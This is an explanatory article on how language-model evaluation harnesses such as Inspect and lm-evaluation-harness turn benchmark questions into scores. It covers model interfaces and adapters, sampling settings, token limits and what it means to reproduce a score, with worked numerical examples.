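# Reproducible evaluation harnesses for many language models: common interfaces, caching and concurrency

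## What an evaluation harness does and what it means to reproduce a score

An evaluation harness is software that runs language models through benchmarks. A language model is a program that continues a piece of text, and a benchmark is a fixed collection of questions with reference answers and a scoring rule. The harness turns each question into text, sends it to the model, finds the answer in the output, scores it, and averages the scores into the number reported in a paper or on a leaderboard. Most of these steps involve choices that the benchmark doesn't specify, so two people can run the same benchmark on the same model and publish different numbers without either making a mistake, and whether those numbers are comparable depends on the choices made in each harness.

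### One question, from file to log

ARC is a benchmark of 7,787 school-level multiple-choice science questions. In one, an astronomer sees a planet rotate faster after a meteorite impact, and the model must choose the most likely effect from lower density, longer years, shorter days (the correct answer) and stronger gravity. Suppose the harness is Inspect, which the UK government's AI Security Institute develops with Meridian Labs. Inspect's *Tutorial* divides every evaluation into a dataset, a "solver" that produces an answer, and a scorer that grades it.

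The run begins when Inspect reads the record from a file and converts it to its own format, which holds the question, the options and the letter of the right answer, here C. (Inspect calls a question a "sample"; other harnesses call it a "document".) HellaSwag, a benchmark about the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, stores the right answer as a number counted from zero, so the loading code has to turn 2 into C. Code that counted from one would turn 2 into B and mark right answers wrong throughout the benchmark without raising an error. The harness may also shuffle the options and update the letter of the right answer to match. It shuffles them using a seed, a number that fixes where a random-number generator starts, so that the order is the same every time.

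Next the harness writes the prompt, the full text the model will read. In Inspect Evals' *ARC*, the ready-made version of the benchmark for Inspect, an instruction before the question tells the model to respond with only "ANSWER:" and one of the letters A to D. The harness then sends the prompt and its settings in a request, which is one call to a model.

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. As Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out, the model takes the tokens so far and computes a raw value, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and starts over. Temperature, written $T$, controls how adventurous the pick is,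 by dividing each logit $\ell_i$ before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

Suppose that after "ANSWER:" the model gives C a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4 at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises C to 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of C approaches 1. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and users normally request it by setting the temperature to 0. This model gets the planet question right six times in ten at temperature 1 and, in principle, every time at temperature 0. Some software also accepts a seed for the draws among tokens. This seed is separate from the one that shuffled the options, and a paper that reports "seed 42" may mean either.

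Suppose the model returns "ANSWER: C". An extractor is the rule that picks the final answer out of the text. According to the UK AI Security Institute's documentation, the extractor that Inspect offers for this format takes the letter, word or rest of a line that follows "ANSWER:". Here it takes C, which matches the reference, so the question scores 1. If the model had written "The planet's days will get shorter", its answer would have been correct but scored 0, because the institute's *Scoring Policy* counts an answer in the wrong format as incorrect and keeps it in the denominator. Imagine 100 questions with 80 correct letters, 15 wrong letters and 5 correct sentences without a letter. Inspect's rule gives 80%. A harness that dropped the unreadable answers would report 80/95, or 84.2%, and a human grader who accepted the correct sentences would give 85%.

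(There is a route without any generated text. Where the software exposes the model's probabilities, a harness can compute how probable the model finds each option and take the highest as its answer. This is log-likelihood scoring, and it needs no extractor.)

Because sampling is random, a harness can run the same question several times. Each independent run is called a repeat, or an "epoch" in Inspect. The harness then combines the results into one score per question, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* lists several ways to do this. If the model gets the planet question right in four of five repeats, the default method, taking the mean, gives 0.8. Taking the most common result gives 1, and requiring all five to be right gives 0. Readers need to know which method was used to interpret a score based on repeats.

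Finally, the harness averages the scores over the questions. For right-or-wrong scores, the average is the accuracy $p$, and with $n$ questions its standard error is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, the standard error at 80% accuracy is 3.1 percentage points, which is more than many of the improvements people announce on it. Inspect writes a log that includes the settings and averages for the whole run, and the input, reference answer and score for each question.

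### Benchmark, inference engine and scaffold

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, call the benchmark the *what* of an evaluation and the harness the *how*. The planet question and the letter C come from ARC, while Inspect Evals supplies the instruction about "ANSWER:" and the choice of extractor. People confuse the two because harnesses include benchmarks (Inspect has over 200), and "an ARC score" is in practice a score on a particular version of ARC.

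The inference engine, commonly vLLM or SGLang, is the software that computes the model's output from its weights, the numbers learned in training. A harness can often run the same benchmark on different engines, but changing the engine can change the output. In *The Language Model Evaluation Harness*, Gao, Tow and colleagues (2024) treat Hugging Face's Transformers library as their reference and warn that vLLM's output occasionally differs from it. When a company serves the model over a network, harness users usually cannot see which engine is running.

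A scaffold is harder to tell apart from a harness, partly because some writers call it a harness too. It is the program that lets a model act, and it has its own tools, loop and prompts. In one of Inspect's examples, the model has to find a hidden string on an isolated Linux machine. The scaffold passes the model's commands to the machine and returns the results, repeating this until the model submits an answer or the conversation reaches 30 messages. This loop replaces the single request used for the planet question, and a finished coding agent such as Claude Code can take the loop's place. The harness can still score the planet question without a scaffold, but if a scaffold runs without a harness, the model can act and nothing scores the result.

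The two interact, though. The same example allows three attempts, so the model may try again after a wrong submission. If each attempt succeeded half the time, independently of the others, the same model would score 87.5% on the same benchmark with three attempts and 50% with one.

### Three meanings of "reproducible"

In the strictest sense, a score is reproducible if a second run returns identical text for every question. In a looser sense, the text can differ as long as every question gets the same verdict. In the loosest sense, verdicts can change too, as long as the two runs' averages agree within their uncertainty.

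The stricter senses imply the looser ones only if the rest of the harness stays fixed. Identical text can lead to different verdicts if someone edits the extractor between runs, and identical verdicts can lead to different averages if the averaging method changes. MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, covers 57 subjects of different sizes. Biderman and colleagues point out that its official script averages over all questions, whereas some people average the subject averages. For two subjects, one with 100 questions at 90% and one with 900 at 60%, the first method gives 63% and the second 75%.

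This invented example reproduces a score in the loosest sense but not in the other two. A model answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions twice at temperature 1, writing a few sentences of reasoning before each letter. Hardly any of its answers match word for word across the two runs. The first run gets 800 questions right (80.0%) and the second 806 (80.6%), but 30 questions went from right to wrong and 36 from wrong to right, so 66 verdicts changed.

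Biderman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in a score. One is how much the score would change with fresh questions from the same source. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness estimates this by default, and here it is about 1.3 points for each run. The other is how much the score changes when the same model answers the same questions again. The second kind is relevant to the 0.6-point gap because both runs used the same 1,000 questions, and the 66 changed verdicts give an estimate of it. If changes in either direction are equally likely, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{66}/1000$, or 0.8 points, so a gap of 0.6 is unremarkable.

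Suppose instead that the second run gets 820 right, with 20 questions going from wrong to right and none going from right to wrong. The 95% confidence intervals for the two runs overlap, at roughly 77.5 to 82.5 and 79.6 to 84.4, and anyone who saw only the averages would probably call the score reproduced. But if each change were equally likely to go either way, all 20 would go the same way only about once in 500,000 times. Something in the set-up changed, perhaps because a new extractor accepts a lower-case "c". Checking whether the intervals overlap is therefore a weak test for a rerun on the same questions. The stronger test requires the verdict on every question, which a published average does not include.

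The loosest sense of reproducing a score is usually enough for ranking models, provided that someone has measured the uncertainty. Biderman and colleagues illustrate why this measurement matters with data from Kamilė Lukošiūtė, who plotted the scores of several OpenAI and Anthropic models on the science benchmark GPQA, first from a single run and then with confidence intervals from ten runs. The two plots suggest very different conclusions about which model is better.

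### From one-off scripts to shared harnesses

Research groups used to write their own scripts to score models on other people's benchmarks. Biderman and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone, in which each group reimplements the benchmark from an incomplete description and passes on its own version. Small details get lost. For example, ARC consists almost entirely of four-option questions, but at least one has five, and three HumanEval problems lack the example tests that all the others include. Many benchmarks also predate prompting, so their creators never published code for running them that way. A shared harness gives every group the same implementation and a version number to cite.

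EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, maintains lm-evaluation-harness and released version 0.4.13 in August 2026. Its developers call it an "orchestration" library because they want it to run any benchmark on any model, and they take no position on which benchmarks matter. HELM, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), instead started with a chosen set of benchmarks and measures. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran 30 models on HELM's core benchmarks under standardized conditions and hoped to maintain it as a "living benchmark". Active development of HELM ended on June 1, 2026. Volunteers now look after the code, and nobody will add features or new leaderboard results, according to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Parts of HELM may also break, according to the policy, as outside services change or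 companies withdraw models, so an unchanged harness does not guarantee that anyone can reproduce an old score.

Inspect is newer. The UK AI Security Institute made it public in May 2024, and the institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* counts more than 240 contributors since. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behavior, replaced its internal framework with Inspect after a three-month trial. Hugging Face, which runs the largest platform for sharing models, maintains lighteval, and its *Lighteval* documentation now recommends running lighteval on Inspect. lmms-eval, from the research group LMMs-Lab, started as a fork of lm-evaluation-harness and extends it to images and other media. Agreement between two harnesses is weaker evidence when they share code. If lighteval runs on Inspect, a bug in Inspect can affect both scores equally.

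### Where harnesses break

In May 2026 Zhao and colleagues published what they describe as the first study of evaluation harnesses as software products. They selected 57 open-source harnesses and collected 19,638 issues from GitHub, the site where users of such software report bugs, request features and ask questions. Two researchers labeled a sample of 377 by hand, and a language model, which they calibrated against those labels, sorted the rest. That left 16,560 issues that had to do with running evaluations. The study divides the work of a harness into five stages:

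| Stage | What happens there | For the planet question |
|---|---|---|
| Provisioning | Installing software, setting up access | Installing Inspect, entering a key for the model's service |
| Specification | Connecting the model, the data and the references or judges | Choosing the model, loading ARC, storing C as the answer |
| Execution | Running the model | Sending the request |
| Assessment | Scoring answers and averaging | Extracting the letter, marking it, computing accuracy |
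| Reporting | Presenting results | Opening the log in a viewer |

In the table, a judge is a model that grades another model's answers. Specification, the stage where a harness depends most on things its developers do not control, accounts for 41.4% of the issues. Failed logins, changed addresses and request limits at remote model services cause almost half of the problems with preparing models. Benchmark files that moved or changed format cause most of the problems with preparing inputs.

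The study also sorts the issues by cause. Scoring errors, meaning code that runs but gives a wrong result, make up only 8.3%. Missing features (24.3%), poor documentation (20.3%) and missing checks on inputs and outputs (17.2%) are all much more common. Within the assessment stage, though, scoring errors are the largest single cause, at 25.9%. Only 13 of the 57 harnesses (22.8%) can estimate the uncertainty of a score, which bears on the loosest sense of reproducibility.

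Zhao and colleagues conclude that the main engineering burden is getting evaluations to run rather than computing metrics. This seems right as a description of maintainers' workload, but the 8.3% is not the chance that a score is wrong. The figures count reports without weighing their severity, and popular projects attract more reports. Users who never get past installation also have no chance to notice a scoring problem. Most importantly, a wrong formula is less likely to be reported than a failed login, because the run still finishes and produces a plausible number.

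The study's examples show that catching such errors takes luck. One metric in Hugging Face's Evaluate library was meant to measure the overlap between a predicted region of an image and the true one, but its formula left out the area that the model had wrongly included. With 80 pixels correctly marked, 20 missed and 60 wrongly included, the overlap is 80/160, or 0.5, but the faulty formula gives 80/100, or 0.8. A user found the error by checking the output against another implementation. In lm-evaluation-harness, a bug pushed one model's scores close to the maximum of 1.0 on every summarization task in the LongBench benchmark. A user found it by comparing the scores with published results, but would probably have missed a bug that raised them by only two points.

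## The common interface through which a harness calls every model

Every model service and inference engine has its own request format. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* lists support for over 20 services, so connecting each of its 200-odd benchmarks to each service separately would take more than 4,000 pieces of code. With a common format, each service needs only one adapter, which translates the requests from every benchmark. A benchmark can only request what the common format can express. An adapter can also alter a request even when the benchmark's own code stays the same.

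### Three request types in lm-evaluation-harness

A benchmark in lm-evaluation-harness can make three types of request, all in plain text. According to LM Evaluation Harness' *LM Base Class*, their inputs and outputs should not depend on how a model splits text into tokens. The adapter does the splitting, so the author of a benchmark doesn't need to know how each model does it.

A log-likelihood request contains a context $x$ and a continuation $c$. The adapter splits the continuation into tokens $c_1, \dots, c_m$ and returns the logarithm of its probability:

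$$\log P(c \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(c_i \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1})$$

It also returns whether greedy decoding would have produced the continuation. For the planet question, suppose the model gives "shorter" a probability of 0.5 and then "days" a probability of 0.8. The option "shorter days" has a probability of 0.4, with a logarithm of −0.92. If "stronger gravity" has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, its logarithm is −1.31, so "shorter days" scores higher. The benchmark's author has to put the space before "shorter" in the continuation rather than the context, because many models have different tokens for a word with and without a leading space.

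A rolling log-likelihood request scores a whole text without a context. Researchers use it for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text. If a text is longer than the model can process at once, the adapter scores it in windows. In the documentation's example, the text has ten tokens and the model takes four at a time, so the adapter scores the first four tokens, then the next four, then the last two. It fills the rest of the last window with earlier tokens to give the model as much context as possible, but doesn't count them twice. The adapter returns one total for the text, so the benchmark can divide it by the number of words or bytes, which, unlike the number of tokens, is the same for every model.

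The third type, generate-until, contains a text and settings. The adapter returns what the model generates until it reaches the token limit or a stop sequence, a string such as "Question:" that marks the end of the answer.

These types work well for base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to act as chat assistants. They work less well for tool use because none of them has a field for tool definitions. Generate-until returns only a string, which doesn't show whether the model finished its answer or reached the token limit.

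Closed models are a bigger problem, because log-likelihood requests need the probability of text that the model did not write. According to LM Evaluation Harness' *API Model Backend*, these requests work only with completion endpoints, which continue raw text, and not with chat endpoints, which take a list of messages. NVIDIA's *Log-Probability Evaluation* explains that the harness also needs the model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Many companies don't expose the probabilities. Biderman and colleagues point out that outside evaluators must then score generated text or trust the developer's own numbers.

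### One call in Inspect

Inspect uses a single call, `generate`, for every model. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.model* gives the call's main inputs as a list of messages, the tools the model may use, an instruction about which tool to prefer, and a settings object. The call returns an object that holds the model's message, the number of tokens used, the reason the model stopped, and the model's name. A benchmark can therefore include a long conversation that uses tools, and it can distinguish a finished answer from a truncated one.

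This design has weaker support for token probabilities. One setting returns the probabilities of the tokens that the model generated, and the reference lists seven services and engines that support it, but not Anthropic or Google. Some of the seven can also return up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, which is usually enough to compare the answer letters A to D. HellaSwag's endings are whole phrases that the model didn't generate, so scoring them requires another setting, which returns the probabilities of tokens in the prompt. The reference lists that setting for vLLM only.

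Messages are also an awkward format for base models. Inspect's separate adapters for these models, described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Model Providers*, accept a single user message and send its content as raw text. They can also send a ready-made list of token IDs instead. The log still shows whatever text the benchmark's author put in the message, so if the text and the tokens don't match, the log will show a prompt that the model never received.

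HELM takes a third approach and uses one request object for both purposes. The harness can set a field in that object to request the prompt along with the completion, which lets it collect probabilities for the prompt too.

### One request on its way through an adapter

Suppose a benchmark gives a model the planet question and a tool for searching an encyclopedia. The request contains a system message with general instructions, a user message with the question, the tool's definition, and the settings.

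If the model runs on the evaluator's own machine, the adapter or the engine joins the messages into one text using the model's chat template, which marks where each message starts and who sent it. The template normally comes with the tokenizer. If it doesn't, lm-evaluation-harness can fall back on a generic template, but it logs a warning that this is very error-prone, because the developers may have trained the model with a different one. lm-evaluation-harness applies a template only if the user asks for it, so a chat model can also receive the planet question as raw text. When a company serves the model, the adapter usually sends the messages as a list, and the company applies its template where the evaluator can't see it.

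The system message may not reach the model in its original form. According to LM Evaluation Harness' *Custom Model Backend*, an adapter in lm-evaluation-harness can use a system message only if it implements three extra methods for chat templates. LiteLLM, a library that translates requests from OpenAI's chat format for many other services, has an option that remaps system messages for models that don't accept them, as its *Input Params* explains. Another option inserts user or assistant messages where a model requires the two roles to alternate, so the model can receive messages that aren't in the benchmark.

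Tool definitions normally go in their own field. If a model or service lacks this field, Inspect can emulate it by writing the definitions into the prompt between tags and asking the model to write its tool calls between other tags. The UK AI Security Institute notes that how well this works depends on the model and the tool's complexity, and recommends native support where it exists. In the planet example, a model with emulated tools has to learn the calling format from the prompt, while the model it is compared with may have been trained for months on the format it uses.

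When the model reasons and then calls the search tool, the program runs the search and sends a second request with the whole conversation so far. Whether that request includes the model's earlier reasoning depends on the interface. OpenAI has two, the older Chat Completions and the newer Responses. With Responses, Inspect receives the reasoning in encrypted form and sends it back with the next request. Other companies have copied both formats. Meta returns no reasoning through its version of Chat Completions, and xAI, which develops Grok, returns only a summary. The model then has to continue from the tool call and its result without the reasoning that led to the call.

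Google's Gemini models attach a "thought signature" to each tool call, which the client is supposed to send back. The operator of a LiteLLM server can give a model any name, and if the name didn't contain "gemini", LiteLLM removed the signature from the call's identifier and sent a placeholder instead. According to Google's documentation, the placeholder degrades the model's performance, so renaming a model could have lowered its score. To prevent this, Inspect now also sends the signature in a second place.

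lm-evaluation-harness has a different difficulty with reasoning, because generate-until returns one string. For several local engines, users can specify the marker that ends the reasoning, and the adapter removes everything before it, an option that the *Language Model Evaluation Harness* gained in July 2025. If a user forgets the marker, an extractor that looks for the first letter may pick up "it could be B" from the reasoning when the final answer was C.

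Adapters also change from one version to the next. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) lists several relevant changes from October 2026. On October 15, Inspect's developers fixed the LiteLLM adapter so that Grok models and Meta's Muse models keep their reasoning between turns. On October 21, they fixed the Groq and Mistral adapters so that the model receives an error message when a tool fails. Earlier in the month, they corrected the order of text and images in some prompts and warned that baselines may shift on a rerun. Someone who compared a September score with a November score for the same model and benchmark might have mistaken the effect of any of these fixes for a change in the model.

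### Settings that a model does not accept

Several recent models reject settings that benchmarks have used for years. A developer reported on OpenAI's forum that GPT-5 returned an error for a temperature of 0.2 because it accepts only 1 (*GPT-5 models*). Another found that GPT-5.4 rejects stop sequences (*Does gpt 5.4 not support "stop" sequences with the chat.completions api?*). OpenAI's *Create chat completion* confirms that support for settings can differ between models. Anthropic's interface has rejected temperature, top-p and top-k (the last two also restrict the choice of tokens) since its October 21, 2026 version.

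The software between the benchmark and the model can pass on the error, remove the setting or replace it with another value. By default, LiteLLM raises an error for any setting from OpenAI's format that the model doesn't support. Users who want the same code to work everywhere can tell it to drop such settings, as LiteLLM's *Drop Unsupported Params* explains, or to send them anyway. The check covers only OpenAI's settings. LiteLLM treats any other setting as specific to the service and sends it with the request, even a misspelled one such as "temprature".

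Inspect handles each service separately. It removes the temperature from requests to Claude and logs a warning. It also removes the temperature from requests to Kimi K3, a Moonshot AI model with fixed sampling, but the documentation mentions no warning for that model. In lm-evaluation-harness, whoever writes the adapter decides how to handle settings. The example adapter in its guide sends the model's name, the prompt, a token limit (256 by default) and a temperature. A benchmark can also set top-p or stop sequences, but an adapter copied from this example would leave them out without a warning.

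| What the benchmark asks for | Software | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.2 from GPT-5 | None (direct call) | OpenAI returns an error |
| An OpenAI setting that the model lacks | LiteLLM, default | LiteLLM raises an error |
| The same setting | LiteLLM, told to drop | LiteLLM removes it |
| Six stop sequences | LiteLLM, default | LiteLLM sends the first four |
| Temperature 0 from Claude | Inspect | Inspect removes it and logs a warning |
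| Temperature 0 from Kimi K3 | Inspect | Inspect removes it |
| Low reasoning effort from Kimi K3 | Inspect | Inspect asks for maximum effort |
| Stop sequences from Meta's Muse Spark | Inspect | Inspect removes them and logs a warning |
| Stop sequences from any model | lm-evaluation-harness, adapter copied from the guide | The adapter leaves them out |

How much a missing setting lowers the score depends on the setting and the model. Suppose a base model, given a few solved examples in the prompt, answers 160 of 200 arithmetic problems correctly, but in half of those 160 cases it then invents and answers another question. With "Question:" as a stop sequence, the score is 80%. Without it, an extractor that takes the last number in the text gets the wrong answer in those 80 cases, and the score falls to 40%. A chat model that stops after its answer would get the same score either way.

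An adapter can fix this case by cutting the returned text at the first stop sequence, though this wastes some tokens. It can't fix temperature afterward, because it can't turn a randomly sampled answer into the one that greedy decoding would have given. If an evaluator sets the temperature to 0 for Claude, Kimi K3 and a model on a local engine, only the local model uses that setting, so a paper that reports "temperature 0" for all three is wrong about Claude and Kimi K3.

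For comparing models, an error is the safest response, since it forces the evaluator to choose a setting and gives them a reason to report it. A warning may go unread in a run with thousands of requests. Silent changes are the hardest to find, and they can happen outside the harness. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, found that Amazon's service did not receive the correct reasoning effort from the router OpenRouter, so the open model gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. Evaluators can check for this by running a few questions at the lowest and highest levels and comparing the length of the answers.

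### Does one interface make scores comparable?

People often defend a comparison between models by saying that all of them went through the same interface. The argument has three premises:

1. The harness gives every adapter the same request.
2. Every adapter delivers the request without changing what it asks for.
3. The same request gives every model an equal chance to use its abilities.

If all three are true, a gap between two scores that is too large to be noise reflects a difference between the models.

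The harness usually gives every adapter the same request, because the benchmark writes it before any adapter receives it. Adapters deliver the request less reliably, as the table shows, and some also give particular models extra help. When a Gemini model produces a malformed tool call, Inspect points out the problem and asks it to try again, up to three times. Until October 2026, Inspect's LiteLLM adapter also added a hint about tool calls to Gemini's system message. The hint may have been meant to make the comparison fairer, but it put Gemini at a disadvantage, and the developers removed it after trials in which it made Gemini 2.5 Pro repeat its tool calls in a loop.

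Even if every adapter worked perfectly, a common interface might not give models equal chances. Almost every service offers a version of Chat Completions, so a harness could send all models the same messages in the same format. Epoch AI collected evidence on how much this can lower scores. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, from using its Responses interface instead. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard chat one on tau-bench, where the model serves a simulated customer.

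With a gap that large, the choice of interface can change which model ranks higher. For example, if model A scored 70% through its native interface and 47% through the standard one, while model B scored 60% through both, B would lead by 13 points on the standard interface and A would lead by 10 on native interfaces.

Both companies benefit from higher scores for their models and want developers to use their interfaces, so their figures deserve some caution. But each compares a model with itself, which is the right way to isolate the effect of the interface. Lost reasoning would also explain why the gap can be so large on tau-bench, where conversations run over many turns. On GPQA-Diamond, where the model answers a single multiple-choice question, Epoch AI found that developers' scores match those from independent runs. The choice of interface probably matters much less there, since the model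 has no earlier reasoning to lose.

According to the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna can call tools through Chat Completions only with its reasoning turned off. A harness that called every model through that interface would test GPT-6 Luna without reasoning on any benchmark with tools, while some competitors could still reason. The comparison would be unfair even though the requests looked the same.

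Evaluators don't need to write a separate connection for every model. Epoch AI calls that work tedious, which is why libraries such as LiteLLM exist, although their extra layer can add bugs. Native interfaces also have their own defaults, which companies change. Perplexity's Sonar model used to search the web on every request. Since the company moved it to a new interface, it searches only if the request includes a search tool, so a benchmark that relied on the old behavior now tests Sonar without web search.

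Another risk is that evaluators adjust the set-up for each model until its score looks right. Epoch AI raises this problem about scaffolds, where customizing for each model can turn into tuning for the benchmark. The same could happen with adapters. An evaluator who keeps improving the connection to one model and leaves the others on their defaults will unintentionally favor that model.

Inspect compromises by keeping the common interface for benchmarks and using native ones underneath. It sends GPT-5 and later models through Responses by default and GPT-4 models through Chat Completions, and the benchmark's code is the same for both. This seems better for benchmarks with several turns because it keeps the question, tools and scoring the same while letting each model receive its own reasoning in the form its developer intended. However, two models run in Inspect may receive requests in different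 formats, so readers need to know which interface each model used.

Evaluators can also measure the interface's effect directly, because Inspect lets them switch many models between the two OpenAI formats with one option. If a model scores 64% through one and 59% through the other on the same questions, and repeated runs rule out chance, then a 3-point lead over a competitor tested through only one interface is weak evidence about which model is better. For GPT-6 Luna with tools, the test would mix two effects, because switching to Chat Completions also requires turning off reasoning. To isolate the interface's effect, the evaluator would have to turn off reasoning in Responses as well.

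## Sampling settings and token limits

Even if an adapter passes on every setting correctly, the evaluator still has to choose the values. In many runs the evaluator doesn't, so the score depends on defaults that neither the evaluator nor the reader has checked. Temperature gets most of the attention in papers, but a setting that ends answers too early can distort the score far more.

### What each setting does

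Because temperature divides every logit before the softmax, the odds between two tokens are

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{(\ell_i-\ell_j)/T}$$

If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, the odds of sampling it rather than the other are 2.7 to 1 at temperature 1, 7.4 to 1 at 0.5 and about 22,000 to 1 at 0.1. Temperature never changes which token is most probable.

Top-k and top-p remove unlikely tokens before sampling. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives the letters C, B, D and A probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, so a top-k of 2 leaves C at 0.625 and B at 0.375 after rescaling. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least $p$. With a top-p of 0.9, C and B reach only 0.8, so D stays and only A is removed. But at temperature 0.5, C and B add up to about 0.93, so an engine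 that applies temperature first removes D, while one that applies top-p first keeps it. Engines differ in this order, so the temperature and top-p values don't fully determine the probabilities. OpenAI recommends changing temperature or top-p, but not both.

Penalties lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared. OpenAI's frequency penalty grows with the number of appearances, while its presence penalty depends only on whether the token has appeared. Many local engines offer a repetition penalty, which divides positive logits by a fixed factor and multiplies negative ones by it. Arithmetic is especially vulnerable to penalties because correct working often repeats numbers. For example, if the correct answer "12" has a logit of 10 and has already appeared in the working, a repetition penalty of 1.1 lowers its logit to 9.1. If "14" has a logit of 9.5 and hasn't appeared, even greedy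 decoding now picks "14".

OpenAI promises only a best effort at repeating the same draws from the same seed, and has deprecated the setting.

The returned text normally leaves out the stop sequence that ended it. If a benchmark stops at "####" and its extractor looks for the number after "####", the extractor will never find anything.

The token limit is the largest number of tokens a model may produce for one answer. In OpenAI's interface, it includes the tokens the model uses for reasoning, which the user can't see. People sometimes confuse it with the context window, which has to hold the prompt and the answer together. Inspect calls the limit on one answer "max tokens" and uses "token limit" for an option that caps the total for a whole question, across all requests.

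Reasoning effort is a level, such as low or high, that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. It doesn't correspond to a fixed number of tokens, and each developer defines its own levels.

### Which value reaches the model

A sampling setting or token limit can come from the command line, a configuration file, the benchmark's code, the harness's defaults, the engine, a file that the developer ships with the weights, or the provider. Usually, an explicit value overrides a default, and the user's choice overrides the benchmark's.

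In Inspect, command-line options override the file that describes a run, according to *Options*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to these settings. Users can also store any option in a file named ".env", which Inspect looks for in the current folder and, if it finds none, in the folders above. A temperature that someone saved for an old project can therefore apply to a new run in a subfolder, even though nobody set it for that run.

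Suppose a user runs an open model on a math benchmark in two harnesses without specifying any settings in either. The model's developer recommends a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a repetition penalty of 1.05 in a file that the engine uses for any setting a request omits. Harness A sends only settings chosen by the user or the benchmark, so here it sends none. Harness B sends its own defaults, a temperature of 0 and a limit of 256 tokens, which is also the limit in lm-evaluation-harness's example adapter.

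| Setting | A sends | In effect with A | B sends | In effect with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Nothing | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p | Nothing | 0.95 | Nothing | 0.95, irrelevant at temperature 0 |
| Repetition penalty | Nothing | 1.05 | Nothing | 1.05 |
| Token limit | Nothing | The engine's default | 256 | 256 |

Both runs used "default settings", but one sampled at random with plenty of room and the other decoded greedily with very little. B's greedy decoding also isn't quite what a reader would expect, since the developer's penalty still applies. (Some engines, such as Ollama, add a penalty of their own.)

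Routers have their own rules about which value applies. OpenRouter ignored the reasoning-effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models until June 22, 2026, so the same request for low effort ran at Claude's default effort in May and at low effort in July. A separate verbosity setting also controls Claude's effort, and it overrides the reasoning-effort setting if a request contains both.

Bugs can cause a model to run with settings other than those requested. The UK AI Security Institute notes that until October 6, 2026, if Inspect sent several requests to Hugging Face's library at the same time, the library could generate every response with the first request's settings. A benchmark configured for temperature 0 could therefore run at temperature 1 if the first request came from another benchmark that used that setting. The error would not appear in a log of the requested settings.

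### How the token limit changes a score

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) measured how the token limit affects Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model answered the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, using greedy decoding with its reasoning mode off. Only the limit changed between runs.

| Token limit | Accuracy | Truncation rate |
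|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

The truncation rate is the share of answers that the limit cut off. It also puts a bound on how far the limit could have moved the score. With greedy decoding, a higher limit should leave the finished answers as they are, so only the truncated ones can change their verdict. If $S$ is the score and $t$ the truncation rate, the score without a limit, $S^*$, satisfies

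$$S - t \le S^* \le S + t$$

The results with a 1,024-token limit put the model's score without a limit between 93.0% and 93.4%. At 512 tokens, the range is 89.0% to 95.0%. At 256, it is 0 to 100%, so the 51.55% score is almost no evidence of how well the model does math. Scores therefore need to be reported with their truncation rates. If model A scores 80% with 1% of its answers truncated and model B scores 75% with 12% truncated, B may well be the better model.

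A truncated answer can still be correct. With a 256-token limit, only 40.8% of the answers were complete, but 51.55% were correct. At least 140 truncated answers were therefore marked correct, presumably because the model had already given its answer and kept writing. An evaluator can't correct a score by dropping the truncated answers or by adding the truncation rate to it.

Reasoning makes truncation worse because it uses up tokens before the answer begins. When Verma turned on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode with a limit of 256 tokens, the model used all 256 on reasoning. Every response was cut off before the answer, and accuracy was 8.4%. In the few responses marked correct, the extractor probably found the right number in the unfinished reasoning. Both the 8.4% and the 51.55% from the ordinary mode mostly reflect the token limit, so the gap between them is not good evidence that reasoning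 makes the model much worse at math.

In a second sweep, Verma raised the limit further. Accuracy was 93.25% at 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and 93.18% at 4,096. Seven final answers differed between 1,024 and 4,096, and one of them went from right to wrong. Since the limit of 1,024 had truncated only two or three answers in the first sweep, most of these differences probably had another cause. Output can vary between runs even with greedy decoding. Average length rose by only 1%, from 290.4 to 293.3 tokens, because most answers ended long before the limit. The main risk of a high limit is that a model stuck in a loop will keep writing until it reaches the limit, and Verma didn't measure how often that happens.

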